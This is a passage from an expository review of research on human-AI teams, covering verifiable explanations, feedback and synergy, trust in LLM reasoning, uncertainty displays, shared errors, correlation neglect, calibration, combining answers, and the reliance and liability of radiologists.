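| Drawn route instead of written route | Large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

A drawn route clearly helped only in the large mazes. A written route ("left, left, up, right") contained the same information but took more work to follow, and people given it accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation. Money also had an effect, as expected under this account. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

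Explanations were unusually well suited to these mazes because every wrong answer had a visible flaw that anyone would find by following the line. Few AI systems have errors that are always this easy to find.

### When checking is possible at all

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters little whether the explanation shows how the AI reached that answer. For example, a person can check a language model's answer against a source the model found after composing it, but not against a complete and accurate list of the model's numerical weights.

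The same explanation format can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can stop there. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may go on to call the film terrible.

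When people can verify answers perfectly, even an inaccurate AI is useful. They accept its correct answers and solve the remaining cases themselves, so a person with accuracy *h* and an AI with accuracy *a* together reach *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time reaches 82% with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same person would reach 98%.

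Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, the team outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. Only three of the other 24 teams did so, and those three also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation.

The pattern is probably less clear-cut than it looks. Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were already public. Bansal and colleagues' survey of earlier work counts one of Fok and Weld's five successes, a trivia experiment, among the studies without synergy because the AI was better than top players.

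### A maze and a medical scan

The two accounts overlap, since Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree and expect that anything making it easier will help, but they stress different things. The written route let people verify the answer as fully as the drawn one did, but it failed because it was tedious to follow. An explanation can also take no effort to read and still not show whether the answer is right. A useful explanation has to let people verify the answer with no more effort than they are willing to make.

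A drawn route does both in a large maze, at least when the AI is right. If the route crosses a wall, the person knows that the explanation is wrong, but the exit could still be correct because another route might lead there. Vasconcelos and colleagues removed this complication by giving every correct answer a valid route. If the task changes slightly, to finding the nearest of three exits, a route to one of them proves little. Fok and Weld expect that people would then need to see the shortest route to each.

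Now take a chest scan on which an AI has diagnosed cancer and coloured the regions that influenced it most. What this heat map is worth depends on what lies under the colour:

- If it is something that a radiologist recognizes on sight, the map works like the drawn route. It replaces a long search with a quick look.
- If it is a shadow that could be a tumour or a scar, the radiologist still has to make the diagnosis. The map has saved some searching but has not verified anything, and it may make the diagnosis look better founded than it is.
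- If the colour lies outside the lung, something is wrong with the AI's reasoning. The diagnosis could still be correct, though, so the radiologist has to start again from the beginning.

A heat map helps a radiologist least when the AI has missed a tumour. When the AI finds no cancer, the map may have no spot to show, so the radiologist has to search the whole scan to verify that answer, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

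This analysis is only a prediction from the two accounts. Fok and Weld's list includes two studies of such maps on image classification, and neither found synergy. But a radiologist knows far more about scans than the typical participant in such an experiment knows about the task.

### Explanations with and without feedback

People can also use explanations without verifying each answer on the spot. If they learn how each case turned out, they can notice over many cases which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. A heat map could then be a useful warning sign even if it proves nothing about the current scan.

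Few experiments have let people learn from feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, which had found that human-AI teams do worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Only ten of the studies gave participants the correct answers during the main task. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback.

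Berger and colleagues then compared the 370 results from these studies by whether people had received feedback and explanations. They measured synergy as Hedges' *g*, the difference in performance between the team and its better member, in standard deviations. A negative value means the team did worse than its better member would have done alone.

| Results included | Number of results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
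|---|---|---|---|
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When people had explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback than without it (95% interval 0 to 0.94). The evidence for a difference was strong, with a Bayes factor of 21, meaning that the data raised its odds 21-fold. When people had no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

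The evidence is stronger for the negative result than for the positive one. Teams given explanations without feedback did worse on average than their better member, and the interval excludes zero. The estimate for teams given both explanations and feedback is positive, but its interval runs from a modest loss to a sizeable gain.

None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues list 24 results with both explanations and feedback, which come from only four studies. In one of these, Bansal's, the team also achieved synergy without explanations, probably because the researchers had matched the AI's accuracy to the participants'. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time accounting for a different feature of the studies, and the direction of the effect never changed.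 This makes it less likely that a single confounding factor explains the effect, but four studies could easily share several such factors.

There is also little direct evidence of learning. Most of the studies reported only average performance, which mixes people's first attempts with their last. Berger and colleagues examined three data sets that recorded each case separately. In these, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

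An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither, over enough cases for them to learn. It is also unclear whether the result carries over to language models, according to idw's press release on the reanalysis, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026).

### Written reasons from language models

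Language models change the problem because they can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, right or wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a study in which 125 high school graduates, in five groups of 25, judged a model's answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an argument but not to solve most of the problems. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment.

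One group saw only the model's answer. Other groups also saw its reasoning trace (the text the model generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The rejection rates below are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgments |
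|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | about 47% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | about 48% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | about 42% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | about 45% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | about 53% | 60.4% |

One-sided arguments and full traces made people accept more answers, mostly right ones but also some wrong ones. Only the arguments for and against appear to have helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The data do not establish Palod and colleagues' claim that this is the one kind of explanation that genuinely improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The full trace produced just as many correct judgments, and with about 200 judgments per group, even the gap between 53.8% and 60.4% could be chance. Palod and colleagues also say that traces and one-sided arguments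 increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that measure, the group that saw no explanation did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the group that saw full traces.

A more robust finding is that people are poor at finding flaws in an argument whose conclusion they accept. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in models' step-by-step reasoning. Readers' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the final answer, and those who agreed more found fewer of the errors. Missing steps were hard to notice, perhaps because readers supply them without realizing it. A written argument would work like the drawn route only if people read it critically, and most don't seem to.

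Sources let people check an AI's answer against something other than the AI's own argument. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which 16 people answered factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of 34 cases when it was right and in 9 of 13 cases when it was wrong. Asking follow-up questions rarely helped. On a second attempt, people were given suggested prompts, such as a request to explain why the answer might be wrong, but they kept their earlier answer in 44 of 47 cases. Across both attempts, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked its sources.

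The researchers then ran a larger controlled experiment that varied whether answers came with explanations and with clickable sources. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and self-contradictory explanations made them rely less on wrong ones. The verifiability account would predict the effect of self-contradictory explanations, because readers can find a contradiction without knowing the subject.

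### Uncertainty from language models

A language model's output can also show uncertainty about the whole answer, each reasoning step, or single words. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these options with showing no uncertainty. Its 192 participants, none with medical jobs, each answered eight hard medical questions with help from a model that gave wrong answers to half. They could also follow links or search the web.

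None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy, which was 65.7% with the plain answer and between 61.7% and 64.8% with the others. But people agreed with the model more often when doubtful words were shaded red (73.0% of cases, compared with 67.4%). When each step of the reasoning had a percentage, they were less confident in their own answers, yet they followed links less often (31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7%) and searched the web less.

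Participants who saw step-by-step uncertainty seem to have relied on it instead of checking outside sources, much as the nuclear crews may have relied on the extra screens instead of reading their instruments. Relying on the percentages would make sense if they were reliable, but the model's confidence was often high when it was wrong. The researchers deliberately left this uncorrected to keep the test realistic. They also calculated uncertainty differently for words than for steps and whole answers, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in the results.

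Confidence scores are least helpful when a person has to choose between conflicting answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, a team first gave its own answer and then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AIs. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AIs, which no one could do in advance, would have been right 77.6% of the time. But when teams relied on confidence scores to revise an answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time. The AIs came from different builders, and a confidence score of 90% did not mean the same thing for each of them.

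Explanations that cited specific clues in the question worked better, and teams that saw them dropped wrong answers 12% more often. Gor and colleagues also compared which features of explanations predicted correct answers and which predicted the players' choices. Correct answers tended to come with coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question, while players favoured explanations with quotations and wording close to the question's. The use of evidence from the question was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both.

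The players also learned during the tournament, since the game showed them which answers were right. When their two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. This fits Berger and colleagues' view of feedback, but the tournament was not designed to test it. Topics changed from round to round, and the later rounds were knockout games, so the weaker teams had already been eliminated.

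## Relative skill and shared errors

Even with good explanations, a person adds little to an AI that makes the same mistakes. A pair can beat its better member only if each is right on some cases where the other is wrong, and someone can tell which cases those are. Suppose an AI is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and a person on 700:

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 600 | 200 | 800 |
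| **AI wrong** | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

If the pair chose the right answer whenever either of them had it, they would get 900 cases right. The gain over the AI comes entirely from the 100 cases that only the person gets right, because the AI is also right on the other 600 cases the person gets right.

The hard part is choosing correctly in the 300 cases where exactly one of the two is right. Someone who flips a coin in those cases gets 750 of the 1,000 right overall, which is worse than leaving everything to the AI. To beat the AI, they have to choose correctly in more than 200 of the 300. This is another form of the break-even condition for overriding an AI.

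With the same two accuracies, the best possible result depends on how many errors the person and the AI share:

| Errors | Only AI right | Only person right | Neither right | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person makes every error the AI makes | 100 | 0 | 200 | 80% |
| As in the table above | 200 | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| Independent | 240 | 140 | 60 | 94% |
| None shared | 300 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

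Accuracy scores alone therefore cannot show whether a pair is worth forming. One has to compare the answers case by case.

When a human and an AI would each get a case wrong alone, they can sometimes get it right by combining their evidence. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. Together, their evidence might lead to the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease so rare that neither the physician's evidence nor the AI's is enough to justify treatment, though the two together may be.

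In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people made fewer errors when advised by an AI whose mistakes they were less likely to share. The 144 participants classified 15 distorted photographs with advice from one of two AIs, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained to do well on images that people find hard. Each AI was wrong on four of the photographs, and without advice people were wrong about 30% of the time. With the ordinary AI, the person was right and the AI wrong in 6.4% of cases, and the pair's error rate was 24.7%. With the other AI, the person was right and the AI wrong in 24.8% of cases, and the pair's error rate was 14.6%.

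With the specially trained AI, people also realised 89% of the gain available from their own right answers, compared with 58% with the ordinary AI. Perhaps the specially trained AI's mistakes stood out because they fell on photographs that people found easy. But this AI was less accurate on the full set of test images, with an error rate of 33.8% compared with 26.7% for the ordinary AI. Because the researchers chose the 15 photographs so that the two AIs would be equally accurate on them, the experiment cannot show whether the specially trained AI would be the better choice overall.

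### Which member is better alone

The 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues is the best-known evidence on how often pairs beat their better member. Berger and colleagues later re-examined its data. The table breaks down the meta-analysis's results, with synergy again in standard deviations.

| Results included | Number of results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
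| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Deciding | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better member, but better than the person alone when the person was. Two of the experiments are easy to compare because they used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was 73% accurate in both. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, people were much less accurate than the AI, and the pair scored 4 points lower than the AI. In the other, on photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%, well above either the people or the AI alone.

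Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but part of the reversal comes from the standard of comparison. When the person is better than the AI, the pair only has to beat the person's own score, so synergy and augmentation are the same thing. When the AI is better, the pair has to beat the AI, usually with a less accurate person making the final decision. People did better with the AI than alone in both situations, by 0.74 standard deviations when the AI was better and 0.40 when the person was.

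The table also compares deciding, which means choosing from a set of options or giving a number, with creating, which means producing something open-ended such as a text or an image. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation suits human-AI pairs because it combines parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, but the gain for creation is not, and the estimate of that gain is based on only 34 results. Not every creation task showed a gain. In one experiment, summaries that an AI wrote and people edited scored 5.5 on a seven-point quality scale, compared with 4.7 for the AI's unedited summaries and 5.8 for those people wrote from scratch.

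### Whether the result holds for newer AI

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they provide little evidence about modern language models. Most involved decisions. *Humans and AI* (2024), an MIT Sloan press release about the research, mentions spotting deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing medical cases. In 65 of the 370 results, the researchers made up the AI's answers instead of using a working system. Another 107 came from simple statistical models, which had the largest losses, with an average synergy of −0.59. For deep learning systems, the average was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

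Average synergy also rose with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023. In 2024, it was equally reasonable to predict that better AI would increase synergy, in line with this trend, or that it would reduce synergy, because stronger models more often outperform their human partners and synergy was negative in such pairs.

The newer evidence favours the pessimistic reading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI from 420 papers that had almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but human-AI pairs did worse on average than the better of the two working alone (average synergy −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

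The estimate of synergy is less secure than the number of papers suggests. It comes from 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments. AI agents also searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data. An agent built on a different company's model re-checked 30 papers and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes, but humans checked only a small sample. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the systems in it are probably older than the ones people now use.

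In the newer analysis, explanations were associated with greater augmentation, perhaps only because they made people agree more with an AI that outperformed them. Synergy was higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as hypotheses for future experiments to test, since studies that divide the work may differ from other studies in additional ways.

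### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also lose accuracy by misjudging how much the AI's advice adds to what they already know. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not. A blood test multiplies the odds of disease by four, but the physician's examination divides them by six. The odds are then 4 to 6, a 40% chance of disease, so the physician should conclude that the patient is probably healthy. An AI that has seen only the blood test reports odds of 4 to 1. If the physician treats this as new evidence, they count the blood test twice, arrive at odds of 16 to 6, or about 73%, and conclude that the patient probably has the disease.

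Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. A model from MIT and Northwestern University works out its consequences for human-AI pairs. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, set it up as follows:

1. A question has two possible answers, both equally likely at the start. The evidence consists of cues, each of which is an imperfect hint.
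2. The person has some of the cues and the AI has some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has.
3. The person and the AI each add up their cues into a score. Its sign favours one answer or the other, and its size reflects how strong the evidence is.
4. The person multiplies the AI's score by their trust in it, *t*, adds the result to their own score, and picks the answer that the total favours. Full trust means a *t* of 1.

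Someone who neglects the overlap adds the AI's score as if every cue in it were new, instead of adjusting the weights on the two scores.

Let *P* and *A* be the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence. The person alone is right with probability Φ(√(*P*/2)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The same formula with *A* gives the AI's accuracy. If the person neglects the overlap, the pair's accuracy is

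Φ( (*P* + *tA*) / √(2(*P* + *t*(*t* + 2λ)*A*)) )

The overlap appears only under the square root, where it makes the total noisier because the error from a misleading shared cue enters the total twice.

The table applies the formula to a person who is right 76.0% of the time when working alone, fully trusts the AI, and already has 90% of its cues. The last column shows the best this person could do with the same two scores.

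| AI alone | Pair, if the person neglects the overlap | Pair, if the person allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| 65% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| 74% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| 77% | 76.9% | 77.0% |

In this example, when the AI's accuracy rises from 56% to 65%, the pair's accuracy falls from 75.7% to 75.1%. The better AI has more cues, but the person already has nearly all of them and so double-counts more evidence. As the AI improves further, the benefit of cues the person lacks begins to outweigh the harm from double-counting. The AI starts to help when it is about 74% accurate, and above about 77% it is more accurate alone than with the person.

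Kong and colleagues thus divide the possibilities into three regions, where the best choice is the person alone, the pair, or the AI alone. A weak AI can do harm only if λ exceeds 1 − *t*/2, which is half of its cues at full trust and three-quarters at half trust. Trusting the AI less therefore protects people from double-counting, but a strong AI then outperforms the pair sooner. A person who allowed fully for the overlap and weighted the AI correctly would never do worse than the better of the two alone.

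In the model, neglecting the overlap does little harm. Even if the person in the example already had all the AI's cues, it would lower performance by at most about 1.3 percentage points at full trust. Overtrust could increase this loss.

Kong and colleagues then estimated overlap and trust from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers paired with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers paired with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5% and the model alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to tell which did better.

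The workers gave the AI only about 28% of the weight it deserved. Estimated overlap was also low, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. At this level of trust, the model predicts that a better AI would make the pair worse only when overlap exceeds about 86%. Overlap in ChatBench was far below that, so it cannot test the prediction. The data also rule out the possibility that workers ignored overlap completely, but they do not show how well workers allowed for it.

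Too little trust was a larger problem with GPT-4o. When its answer differed from theirs, workers followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that weighed the worker's confidence against the AI's record on each question followed it 92% of the time and raised the pair's accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below the AI's own. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers.

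### Information the AI lacks

A person's most valuable cues are the ones the AI lacks. In another experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from an AI that had each house's address, size and number of rooms. Some participants also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have. The AI's average error was $163,080. People who worked with the AI but had no photograph did about as well, with an average error of $160,095, while those who had the photograph averaged $148,009. Working alone, people with the photograph were much less accurate than the AI, with an average error of $200,510. A less accurate person can therefore improve on a more accurate AI, at least when the person has information the AI lacks.

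A confidence score does not show people how to combine the AI's answer with information the AI lacks, even if the score is calibrated. A calibrated score matches how often the AI is right, so answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Suppose an AI gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of being ill, and 70 of them are ill. A physician examines them and finds that 50 look ill and 50 look well. The table shows two hospitals where this could happen.

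| | Ill among those who look ill | Ill among those who look well | Correct if the physician follows the AI | Correct if the physician overrules it for those who look well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 48 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 70 | 76 |
| Hospital B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70 | 50 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated in both hospitals. In hospital A, the physician should overrule it for patients who look well. In hospital B, the examination adds no information beyond the AI's score, and overruling the AI would be a serious mistake. The score is 70% in both hospitals, so the physician cannot tell from it which hospital they are in.

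*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez showed that when a person has extra information, the AI's confidence should be calibrated separately for each level of the person's confidence. In hospital A, that would mean showing 96% for patients who look ill to the physician and 44% for those who look well. To do this, the system would need to record the physician's judgment before giving its own.

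Experiments also suggest that ordinary calibration matters less than expected. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the AI's stated confidence was skewed than when it was accurate. Cao and colleagues found that confidence scores helped, but calibrated scores helped no more than uncalibrated ones.

Professional radiologists also have trouble combining AI predictions with their own information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

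Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information, a mistake called correlation neglect. The first mistake also appears in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate study of how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations. In Kong and colleagues' model, the two mistakes can partly offset each other, because someone who gives the AI little weight also double-counts less of the information they share with it. So if that overlap is large and the AI is weak, persuading radiologists to trust it more could make their diagnoses worse.

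It is unclear how far the experiment reflects ordinary practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) describes it as a lab-in-the-field study of 227 radiologists examining chest X-rays, and contrasts it with data on an AI that radiologists used to diagnose real patients. In the clinical data, radiologists' disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. They may have learned when the AI was right or begun to defer to it.

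### Combining answers by rule

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Someone still has to assign the cases, but it need not be the radiologist.

An AI can make that choice itself. In one experiment from the 2024 meta-analysis, an AI estimated how likely a person was to classify each image correctly, and handed over the images it predicted the person would classify better. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. This works only if the system can predict where people do better. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that such prediction becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and that it may be impossible if the person relies on information the system cannot observe.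 For example, a system without access to the house photographs could not tell which ones would change a person's estimate.

Another option is to collect answers separately and combine them afterwards. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) did this with written descriptions of medical cases. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the study covered more than 2,100 cases and over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five AI models. The researchers used these diagnoses to simulate different kinds of groups.

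Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the individual professionals on average. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models. Adding one AI model to a group of people substantially improved its diagnoses, and so did adding one person to a group of AI models. The researchers attribute this to people and AI models making systematically different errors. When the AI models were wrong, a person often knew the right diagnosis.

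The advantage was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible diagnoses. One likely reason is that agreement is stronger evidence of a correct answer when there are more possible wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, two people who are both wrong must give the same answer. With hundreds of possible diagnoses, two wrong answers will usually differ unless the same thing misled both people. If a physician and an AI independently name the same rare disease, they are probably right, and a simple rule can detect their agreement without anyone having to judge the AI's reasoning.

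Because the groups were simulated, the physicians could not defer to the AI or double-count its evidence. Physicians in real teams that discuss a case before deciding could do either. The simulated groups' physicians also worked from written case descriptions, so they lacked private information from examining a patient that might have made them more useful.

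## Trust and reliance

In many workplaces, a person sees the AI's recommendation and decides whether to follow it, with no rule for combining the person's answer with the AI's. Trust is only one of the things that determine that decision, though it is the usual explanation.

### Misuse and disuse

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, treats trust as the attitude described earlier, with the added condition that the person stands to lose something. In their account, a person's beliefs about a system, for example that it has worked well so far, produce trust. Trust produces an intention to use the system, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. A pilot who trusts an autopilot may still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than flying by hand.

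In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used the word "misuse" for relying too much on automation and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would help. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit. In the formula for team accuracy, misuse lowers *c* (the share of the system's errors that the person overrides), and disuse raises *f* (the share of the system's correct outputs that the person overrides).

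Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off on 1% of the other flights. About 10 of every 11 alarms will then be false. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm will usually be right, but will also ignore it when the fault is real.

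They also blame designers and managers for "automation abuse", which means automating whatever technology can handle without considering how the people left in the system will perform. This leaves the operator with the remaining tasks and makes both misuse and disuse more likely.

### When trust and reliance differ

A radiologist with 30 scans left to read in an hour may accept readings from an AI she distrusts, because she cannot check them all. Conversely, in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment by Loft and colleagues, people checked a decision aid more when more money was at stake, although the aid was no less reliable.

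What people say about delegating can also differ from what they do. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals 30 minutes with a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so the participants needed a stand-in for that outcome. By default, the agent built one from the same variables it then used for prediction, which produced a meaningless accuracy of over 90%. Eleven of the 20 notebooks contained this flaw.

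Participants with more trust in the agent felt more confident and satisfied and found the work less taxing, but their notebooks were no better. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Actual delegation mattered more, since those who delegated more completed more of the task but were also more likely to produce an invalid solution. Because the study had only 20 participants, Ma and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

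### Who takes the blame

Whether a physician follows an AI may depend on her legal risk as well as her trust in it. Physicians carry much of that risk. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes the head of the Coalition for Health AI as saying that in most US states, health care providers remain liable when something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this risk often gives physicians a reason to follow the AI.

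*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist missed something serious on a scan. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed that caused the patient permanent damage. When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. Only about half did when the AI had missed it too, according to *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025). In a second case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged a lung cancer that the radiologist missed.

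Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew what proportion of the AI's all-clear results were wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from a half to a third with this information.

Treatment decisions show a similar but weaker pattern. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a physician who had consulted an AI about a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The study included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, while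 US courts usually leave the question to a jury.

| Average rating | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted nonstandard dose | Rejected nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | about 6.1 | 5.79 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

All three groups rated rejecting the standard dose as less reasonable than accepting it. The new US results match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same design with 2,000 US adults.

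When the AI recommends the standard dose, a physician who rejects it also departs from standard care, so people could disapprove for either reason. Comparing only physicians who gave the nonstandard dose, some on the AI's advice and some against it, is cleaner because all of them departed from standard care. US adults and German physicians rated the decision significantly higher when the AI had recommended it, but German adults did not. The AI's support therefore seems to give physicians some protection from disapproval, though the differences are under one point on a seven-point scale.

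These experiments measured how people judge physicians in cases that ended in harm. They do not show how physicians behave. Still, a radiologist has an incentive to order a follow-up scan when an AI flags a possible tumour that she doubts, because the scan has little downside for her and ignoring the flag could lead to a lawsuit. If the AI flags nothing but she is worried, ordering the scan is again the safer choice. Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-jury research, worries about such defensive medicine.

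Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 10% of tumours and raise false alarms on 10% of healthy scans, and their errors are independent. If patients have more tests whenever either one suspects a tumour, the two together will miss only 1% of tumours, but 19% of healthy patients will have tests they don't need. Under this rule, the radiologist would be following nearly all the AI's flags, whether or not she agreed with them.

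### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to report it. In the heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues had participants rate the statement "I trust the system" from 1 to 5 after every fifth case. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants rated six statements after each block of 100 missions. A single statement is quick to rate, so researchers can repeat it often and track how trust changes, but one rating is noisier than an average of six.

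Reliance has to be measured from behaviour, so researchers count how often people accept advice, change their answers after seeing it, check it, or leave a task to the system. Acceptance alone can be misleading because the person might have given the same answer anyway. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyzed ten data sets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People's own answers differed from the AI's in only about a third of cases, and only those cases can show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

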